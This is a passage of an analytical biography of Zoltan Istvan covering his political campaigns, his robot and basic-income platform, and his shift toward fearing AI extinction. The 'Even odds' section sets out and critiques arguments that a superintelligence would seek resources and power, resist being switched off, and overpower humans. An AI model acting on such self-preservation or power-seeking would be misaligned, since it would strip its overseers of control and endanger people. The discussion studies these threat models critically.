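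His platform still included a basic income paid for by developing federal land, and he promoted artificial wombs as a way out of the abortion debate. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that solving ageing by 2030 instead of 2050 would save a billion lives. The number is about right, since some 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases of old age, but it is unclear whether anyone could bring the date forward by 20 years.

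He got 45 votes in New Hampshire. Andrew Smith, who runs the University of New Hampshire's polling centre, told the magazine that fringe candidates "essentially have no impact on the race", even in drawing attention to their platforms. But the futurist Glen Hiemstra thought Istvan might help make research on ageing a public priority.

Istvan also got onto the ballot in California, Texas, Oklahoma and Colorado. He withdrew on 19 March 2020, having won about 0.07 per cent of the national Republican primary vote, or roughly 13,500 votes, close to his total in California two years before. According to LPedia, three weeks later he was seeking the Libertarian nomination for vice president, which went to Spike Cohen.

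Istvan seems to have expected this. He later admitted to Newsweek that the Republican run was mainly a stunt to get conservatives interested in his ideas. During the campaign he compared himself to Bernie Sanders, whose message had taken decades to catch on, and said, "I'm in this for 2032, or maybe 2028."

In September 2021 Californians voted on whether to recall Governor Newsom and who should replace him. The *Official Certified List of Candidates* (2021) has 46 replacement candidates, including Wildstar as a Republican but not Istvan. The California Secretary of State certified write-in candidates separately on 3 September (*Secretary of State Weber Certifies Write-in Candidates List*, 2021). Neither Ballotpedia nor LPedia records Istvan as a candidate that year.

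### Governor again, as a Democrat

Istvan launched his second campaign for governor on 29 April 2025, according to the campaign's diary, *News & Events* (2025). Earlier that month, he talked to donors and journalists at events such as his debate with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in San Francisco.

His reason for becoming a Democrat is less clear than his reasons for the earlier switches. He described himself to Shapira as "a right-leaning Democrat". The *Issues* page of his campaign site argues that California needs a business-minded centrist who won't give in to billionaires or "woke cultural crusades", and that liberals will otherwise never catch up with the Republicans nationally. Running as a Democrat also had a practical advantage, because no Republican had won a statewide election in California since 2006.

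Istvan's platform included seven new cities of more than a million people each, though he conceded to Shapira that it might be two or three. He wanted to declare ageing a disease in California and devote one of the new cities to longevity companies. He would have offered free state land to the space industry, made public college and preschool free, and stopped the high-speed railway until the state's finances recovered. He also proposed hiring more police and installing technology to spot hidden guns, recognise faces and predict violence.

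But he told Shapira that basic income was the main thing he supported, and that he was the only candidate for governor who did. He wanted it because he expected most people to lose their jobs.

### Job losses and household robots

The *Issues* page predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence within the year and that manufacturers will build tens of millions of humanoid robots, smarter and more agile than people, during 2026. By its timetable, the robots will start to dominate most workplaces by 2027 and replace half of California's workers by 2030, with nearly all other jobs going soon after.

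Istvan went further with Shapira, predicting that about 90 per cent of people would lose their jobs within five years, or perhaps seven, and that in ten years only 1 or 2 per cent might still be working. Both forecasts could be right if the losses sped up after 2030. But in the same interview he said that AI would "completely decimate the job market" within two to four years, and later that he didn't think people would lose their jobs that quickly during his first term.

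The timetable's predictions about software have aged much better than those about robots. Manufacturers shipped somewhat more than 10,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, so building tens of millions the next year would have meant expanding production at least a thousandfold. Istvan had made a similar mistake in 2016, when he predicted that machines would replace truck drivers within about five years. In both cases he seems to have assumed that once a machine can do a job, it will soon do it everywhere, but factories, regulators and customers rarely move that fast.

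Istvan's answer to the job losses was "One robot, one household," the slogan he gave Shapira. His launch statement, quoted by OnTheIssues, promised that the state would give or lease every household a humanoid robot within four years to help with chores, cooking, childcare and safety. By the time of the interview, he was offering to "lend, lease, or sell" one. He said people had thought he was insane until Tesla announced that it would stop making two of its car models and turn to robots.

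The pledge would cost the state far more if it gave the robots away than if households paid for them. California has about 13.5 million households, and one of the first home humanoids went on sale in late 2025 at $20,000. Giving one to every household at that price would cost $270 billion, more than the state spends from its general fund in a year. If households had to buy or lease the robots themselves, the pledge would amount to little more than encouraging them to do so.

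The robot would also go "to work for people, when possible", so a family could live off its robot's wages. But it's hard to see why an employer would hire a family's robot instead of buying its own. Families would have to rely mostly on the basic income. By 2026 Istvan was willing to fund it from almost anything, including taxes on robots and AI that take human jobs, although in 2017 he had promised to do it without raising taxes.

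He also proposed a working week of one or two days. He told Shapira that he would really like nobody to have to work again, and that he had picked the number so people would think he was "not too crazy".

Fioretti (2025), in *AI e UBI, favole e granchi da aspirante Governatore della California*, a post on an Italian mailing list, said the AI and basic income sections might work as the plot of a political satire, but he found them "funny in all the wrong ways" as real programmes. That criticism seems fair for the timetable and the robots, but less so for the underlying worry, because a state that relies on taxing wages needs some plan for a large fall in employment.

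### The message he dropped

By 2026 Istvan thought AI was as likely as not to kill most people, but the *Issues* page warns only about job losses and the social collapse that would follow. He told Shapira that he had started with "a much more focused doomsday message", which people ignored, and had then moved to basic income, the space industry and a more cheerful tone. The change may have been less sharp than he remembers, because the launch statement already included the household robots.

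Istvan bases his view that talking about extinction loses votes on conversations with people. His campaign asked 33 shoppers at a Santa Monica mall what concerned them most, and seven in ten put affordability and avoiding homelessness first. He said that people like these looked at him "like some freak" when he brought up superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Shapira replied that people living paycheck to paycheck would still want to hear about an asteroid if they could see it through a telescope. Istvan answered that much of the public no longer reasons that way.

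He may be right about the voters, but a mall survey can't show it, because people who name rent as their biggest worry might still support a candidate who also wants to restrict dangerous AI. There is also no sign that the cheerful version won him more support.

He planned to campaign on the popular platform and act on the other one after winning. He said that once in office he would tell people "the real Zoltan is coming out" and make existential risk an absolute top priority. Shapira called this "a little bit of a Trojan horse strategy", and Istvan didn't object.

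The plan is hard to defend, even for someone who shares his fears. Voters who chose him for a robot and a monthly cheque would have had good reason to feel deceived, although he did describe the plan on a public podcast. It would probably also have worked badly. California can regulate AI companies, and in 2025 it passed a safety law for the most advanced models. But stopping superintelligence would mean confronting some of the state's richest companies, and a governor who had left the subject out of his platform could not claim that voters had backed him on it.

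### Withdrawal, and talk of 2028

Istvan never had to make that choice. On 24 February 2026, within weeks of the interview, he announced on X that he was ending his campaign after ten months because he was not competitive enough. Candidates had until 6 March to withdraw from the primary, according to a California Secretary of State memo (2026).

Istvan had told Shapira that the field was so crowded that 15 per cent might be enough for second place. San José Spotlight's *San Jose mayor concedes race for California governor* (2026) reports that in the count the day after the 2 June primary, the Republican Steve Hilton led with 27.8 per cent and the Democrat Xavier Becerra was second with 25.4. Fox News confirmed a week later that they would face each other in November. Matt Mahan, the San Jose mayor whom Istvan had called a pretty good choice, was sixth with 4.1 per cent.

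In July 2024 Istvan told Newsweek that he was considering a third run for the White House in 2028, and that running for governor or lieutenant governor "sets the stage" for it, depending on what happened with the presidency. He reposted the opening of the article on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog under the title *Meet the presidential hopeful who wants to end death*. In the Shapira interview, he said he wouldn't be surprised if Andrew Yang, who had campaigned on basic income in 2020, ran again in 2028, but he didn't mention a run of his own.

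## His columns and talks, and his changing view of artificial intelligence

Istvan has written opinion columns for most of his public life. During the 2016 campaign, IEEE Spectrum described him as a regular writer for HuffPost and Motherboard, Vice's technology site. He has also written for Gizmodo, Newsweek, Quartz and The New York Times. In his columns, he often considers how a new technology would affect a political or religious dispute.

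In The New York Times in 2019, he argued that conservatives should consider supporting artificial wombs to move the abortion debate forward. An artificial womb could let a woman end a pregnancy without ending the life of the foetus. But the technology works too late in pregnancy for most abortions. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs about as developed as a human foetus at 23 weeks alive in fluid-filled bags for four weeks. More than nine in ten American abortions happen in the first 13 weeks. A woman would also have to accept a surgical transfer when a pill would have been enough, and the existence of a child she may not have wanted at all.

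He also wrote that year about the radio chip in his hand. Such chips have no battery and respond only to a reader held very close, so they can unlock a door but can't transmit their owner's location. He has advised the US Navy on using the implant in people.

### AI as saviour

In December 2013 Istvan predicted in HuffPost that "AI Day", the day somebody creates a machine at least as intelligent as a human, would replace Christmas as the world's most important holiday in less than 25 years. He wrote that a self-aware AI connected to the internet might multiply its intelligence thousands of times within days or even hours. He quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought 2029 was a reasonable guess for when human-level AI would arrive.

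Istvan called the machine the "savior of civilization". National Review quoted the phrase and objected that nothing could matter more than the birth of Christ if Christians are right about him, and that even unbelievers value Christmas as a day of unconditional love. It added that computers are "mere lumps of coal". This is a fair reply about Christmas, but it doesn't address the column's weakest assumption, that such a machine would want to save anyone.

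A year later, in *The Transhumanist Future of Christmas*, Istvan described a holiday about 50 years in the future. Families teleport to Kilimanjaro for breakfast, and the household robot implants the new organs people have received as presents. He expected an AI's discoveries in its first year to require rewriting most major science textbooks. He wrote that all this would happen only if people build the AI "and we can keep it from destroying us", his only mention of the danger.

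Istvan gave artificial intelligence a little more space in 2015, in his Gizmodo column "When Superintelligent AI Arrives, Will Religions Try to Convert It?" He called a superintelligent machine a reason for both serious concern and cheer. He interviewed Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor in Florida who thought Christ's redemption extended to AI, and Giulio Prisco, who thought a superhuman AI would find traditional religion petty. Istvan worried that a machine might follow a sacred text literally and add to the world's religious tensions, but he concluded that people might do best to "stand back and listen" to it. The press was more interested in Benek. IEET's *Religion in the Time of Superintelligence* criticizes sensationalist headlines, including one about a nation "filled with robot pastors".

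He also wrote in the column that perhaps an AI should be launched only with people uploaded into it, an idea he later relied on.

By the 2016 campaign he was proposing that a machine should govern. In a column that the Lifeboat Foundation carries, he wrote that some experts expected superintelligence in 10 to 15 years, and he suggested having a robot president that was "totally altruistic" and immune to lobbyists. He said it would calculate the greatest good for the greatest number and act on it. He added that, with luck, technology might make elections disappear.

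The proposal assumes that someone has already solved the hard problem of making a machine altruistic and knowing that it is. Without elections, voters could not remove the machine if its builders had got this wrong. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the novel, because a president who maximised everyone's welfare would sacrifice Jethro Knights to save two other people.

### What changed his mind

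Istvan knew the case for AI doom long before he accepted it. He told Shapira that he had followed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of AI, "from the beginning". So he already knew the warnings when he wrote about AI Day and when he listed rogue AI among the existential risks in his Bill of Rights, but he gave them less weight then.

Istvan credits his changed view of AI to the University of Oxford, where he took a master's degree in practical ethics at around the age of 50. He says he studied under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger of AI a respectable academic subject. Part of his thesis dealt with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. The argument has much the same structure as Pascal's wager, with an AI in place of God. He says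 Oxford made him less passionate about transhumanism and AI, and turned him from someone who announced what was going to happen into "a probability guy".

His columns of January 2025 show that his view of artificial intelligence had partly changed. OnTheIssues quotes him warning in Newsweek that regulation would not remove the danger of autonomous AI, because programmers could still release such systems illegally for fun, for profit or as terrorism. The point is sound, but it is a reason to regulate the few companies that can build the most powerful models, not to give up on regulation.

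That same week an investment newsletter by Maher (2025) quoted Istvan on both sides of the question. He retold Bostrom's example of an AI told to make paper clips, which might turn buildings, animals and people into them if nobody could stop it. He also suggested that AI agents could copy themselves by the million, create cryptocurrencies, grow rich and buy America's national debt. This wouldn't work, because an AI that mints a coin has no money until somebody buys the coin with dollars, and all cryptocurrency was then worth about a tenth of the debt.

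Istvan's fear, as distinct from his change of mind, seems to have come from a party at a San Francisco mansion, where the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium on the "worthy successor". This is Faggella's term for an AI so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future in their place. Istvan says the organisers invited 80 leading AI experts. Half of the people he spoke to thought human-level AI had already arrived, and none expected superintelligence to take more than three to five years. At least four were building bunkers or buying islands. He told Shapira that he was "purely depressed" for two weeks, for the first time in his life.

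The guests were hardly a fair sample of AI researchers, since people who accept an invitation to discuss humanity's successor probably expect one soon. The bunkers are better evidence of worry, because they cost money. But their owners could still have been wrong, and a bunker would probably be a poor defence against something much cleverer than its owner.

Istvan dated the party to about four months before the interview, but Wired had reported on what may have been the same party in June 2025. If so, his next column is surprising. *Let's Build an Automated Abundance Economy* (2025), which CoinDesk published on 3 July, predicts a "global cultural renaissance" once machines do most of the work. It proposes that transparent AI might manage public systems, a milder version of the robot president. He lists surveillance, job losses and the concentration of wealth among the dangers, but not extinction.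 He was running for governor by then and had found that voters disliked the subject.

### Even odds

He was much franker in Shapira's interview for the show *Doom Debates*, recorded around the end of January 2026. Shapira asks every guest for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI destroying humanity or causing a comparable catastrophe. Istvan gave a 50 per cent chance that AI will kill most human beings, probably in less than a decade.

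He gave two arguments for this, and they don't fit together well. One is that nobody can know what will happen, so he can't side with either camp. But ignorance gives even odds only after someone has decided how to divide up the possibilities, and the odds then reflect that division rather than evidence about the world. Istvan divided the other half into three: AI might leave people behind like an anthill in a yard, it might be useful to them, or they might merge with it. Someone who knew nothing and treated all four outcomes as equally likely would put the chance of doom at 25 per cent. Someone who listed several different ways for AI to kill everyone could get well above 50.

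His other argument is about what a superintelligence would do:

1. It would probably take an interest in its own survival, in resources and in power.
2. It would therefore see human beings as a threat, as people see rivals.
3. In a conflict between them the more powerful side wins, and in the long run that would not be the humans.

Istvan calls this predation, a subject he studied at Oxford. If the argument is sound, it supports a figure well above 50 per cent. At one point he said AI was "absolutely gonna devastate us", and he also put the probability that "we're on the Titanic" at almost 100 per cent. His 50 per cent figure may be a compromise, since he finds the argument convincing but has become less certain of his views.

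The comparison with predators is too weak to support the argument. Predators hunt because they evolved to eat prey, and they seldom wipe it out, since they starve when it becomes scarce. Istvan describes something closer to competition for resources. Nobody has bred AI systems to survive by fighting over food, so they would need some other reason to want resources. The second step of the argument is also in tension with the third, because people pose less of a threat to a machine the further it surpasses them.

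Bostrom's work offers a better version of the argument that doesn't rely on predators. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a machine could take resources from people and stop them from switching it off without being hostile to them, as the paper-clip machine does. People would also remain a threat to it for a while, since they could switch it off or build a rival. This version still depends on the machine having a goal its makers didn't intend and pursuing it without limit. Optimists and pessimists mainly disagree about how likely that is, which neither the predator analogy nor a coin toss can settle.

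In 2014 Istvan expected an AI to adopt the Three Laws of his novel, which put one's own survival first and the pursuit of omnipotence second. An AI that adopted them would be the predator he now fears.

He also argued that people never accepted even odds of disaster with nuclear weapons, and put the chance at 8 to 12 per cent. But John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even.

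None of this undermines Istvan's practical conclusion, because a 10 per cent chance of killing most people would be reason enough not to build the machine yet. It is less obvious that a man who wants to live indefinitely should agree, because superintelligence might also be the quickest way to cure ageing, and someone who refuses the risk may die of old age instead.

Whether waiting is the better choice depends on a person's age and how much the delay reduces the risk. Suppose that a superintelligence built now would be equally likely to kill everyone or cure ageing. Istvan was 52 at the time of the interview, and an American man of that age has about a 90 per cent chance of living another ten years. Waiting ten years is then the better bet for him if it cuts the risk from 50 per cent to below about 44. For a man of 80, who has roughly a one in three chance of living that long, a ten-year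 delay isn't worth it even if it removes the risk entirely. So a pause suits Istvan and his two daughters, but an elderly egoist who believed in the Transhumanist Wager would want companies to build the machine sooner.

### A treaty, a pause and a race

Istvan wants people to use AI everywhere and eventually merge with it, but he opposes creating a superintelligence until people can merge with it fully or control it. He compared building one now to inviting more powerful aliens to Earth.

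Some other transhumanists have reached a similar position. James Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, supports gradual, democratic human enhancement but wants a strict immigration policy for machine minds. In a 2010 book that attacked Hughes, the bioethicist Nicholas Agar argued that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. Hughes now thinks Agar described a real danger but blamed the wrong beings for it. Agar's worry still applies to Istvan's exception, though, because a few people who had merged with a superintelligence might be as alien to their neighbours as the machine.

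Asked about policy, Istvan said he would make a deal with China and other countries to stop the AI race, perhaps through a new international body. He supported "one hundred percent" Shapira's suggestion of a treaty organisation with hardware that could pause AI development everywhere, but thought it unrealistic because world leaders are too egotistical. He expected that the world would need a single government with top-down authority and that it would almost certainly not come about peacefully. His novel ends similarly, except that its dictator wants to speed up technology.

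He suspected that Donald Trump's real aim in Greenland was to establish an American sphere for AI, but he offered no evidence beyond his own reading of the strategy.

In the same conversation he said that America needs to win the AI race against China. He can hold both views if the race is for useful AI and the treaty covers only superintelligence. But both depend on much of the same research and the same chips, so a country that is ahead in one is also ahead in the other. Istvan opposes America stopping alone because China would then build superintelligence first. That matters if the winner can control what it builds, but in the half of futures where the machine kills most people, it makes no difference which country built it.

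The solution is an agreement that each side can check. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July 2026 proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Istvan has proposed nothing so specific. He endorsed the pause button without saying who would control it or what a country should do if it suspected the other of cheating.

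### Goertzel, Marks and the rights of machines

Istvan publicly debated Goertzel, whose estimate he had quoted in the AI Day column, in San Francisco on 10 April 2025, according to the *News & Events* page of Istvan's campaign. Their views had diverged by then. In a separate debate with Shapira, published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel is optimistic that superintelligence will benefit humanity and argues for accelerating its development in a decentralised way.

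Decentralisation addresses the fear that a single company or government will own the most powerful machine ever built. But it increases the danger that worries Istvan, because if thousands of people can build a superintelligence, the programmers he warned about in Newsweek are among them, and no treaty could bind them all. Which danger is worse depends on whether a superintelligence would obey its owner. Goertzel's approach makes more sense if a superintelligence would be friendly by nature, and Istvan's does if nobody can yet make one friendly.

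In Mind Matters' *Robert Marks & Zoltan Istvan Debate AI and Transhumanism*, the computer engineer Robert J. Marks argues that AI can never be creative or conscious and never understands what it does. He thinks the danger comes from accidents and malicious people, while Istvan thinks AI could pass beyond human understanding and control. Marks's claim about creativity now looks wrong, since by late 2026 AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Those proofs don't settle whether AI can be conscious, but Istvan's argument doesn't require it to be, because a machine could outmanoeuvre people without feeling anything.

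Whether Marks is right matters a great deal for rights. Istvan's Bill of Rights of 2015 had given sentient AIs the same claims as people, and Prisco told him for the Gizmodo column that human-like AIs "will be persons just like us". If Marks is right, no machine could ever qualify. If he is wrong, Istvan's pause button might stop a conscious being that had done no harm. Preventing such a being's creation is easier to defend, because a being that does not exist has no rights to violate. Istvan's later view is therefore more consistent with his Bill of Rights than it first appears, provided that the pause comes before a conscious AI is created.

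### His forecasts in late 2026

Istvan's predicted date for superintelligence has changed repeatedly, and he seems to have taken it from whichever experts he was quoting. In 2013 he expected a smarter-than-human AI before the end of 2038, and in 2016 he repeated an estimate equivalent to 2026 to 2031. Later, in *How will religions deal with an omnipotent AI?*, he cited a "consensus" of 350 experts that engineers could build a superintelligence by 2060. The number of experts matches a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, but they were far from a consensus, and their combined answers gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2061. In early 2026 he gave Shapira a timeline of three to eight years, a wider range than the three to five he had heard at the mansion.

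The 2013 forecast looks the best of these. By December 2026 AI models could finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and could outscore most specialists on many hard tests. They still failed at much ordinary freelance work, so they were not superintelligent in the sense of beating people at nearly everything. But 2038 no longer seems early, and the range from 2016 has five years left.

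He was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected AI Day to fall on a single date, with an intelligence explosion following within days or hours. Instead, machines surpassed humans at one task after another over several years, and people could disagree about whether AI Day had already come.

In his CoinDesk column of July 2025, Istvan wrote that machines would "probably within five years", or by mid-2030, routinely build homes, grow food, teach children and care for the elderly. Teaching is the furthest along, since a chatbot can already explain fractions to a child. Building houses and lifting frail people out of bed require large numbers of cheap, safe robots, which did not exist in late 2026.

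He also told Shapira that AI would start winning Nobel Prizes in 2027 or 2028. AI may well make discoveries that deserve one, but the science prizes go to people. In 2024, the chemistry award for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who had led the work.

### On the stage

Talks have been as much a part of Istvan's work as columns. He has spoken at the World Bank and to a World Economic Forum council, and has appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast and on C-SPAN. According to the campaign's events page, he also spoke at the British Parliament on behalf of the Enhanced Games, a sports competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs. In May 2025 he discussed AI at a book conference and appeared on the television series *Closer to Truth*.

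Writing may matter less to him from now on. He told Shapira that, after his 30 years in journalism, AI had been the better writer for a year. He also said he always talks to engineers about superintelligence as openly as he did on the show.

At Congreso Futuro 2026, a science and ideas festival in Chile, he gave a talk whose Spanish title calls AI the most challenging invention of our times. The recording went up on YouTube on 25 February, the day after he left the governor's race.
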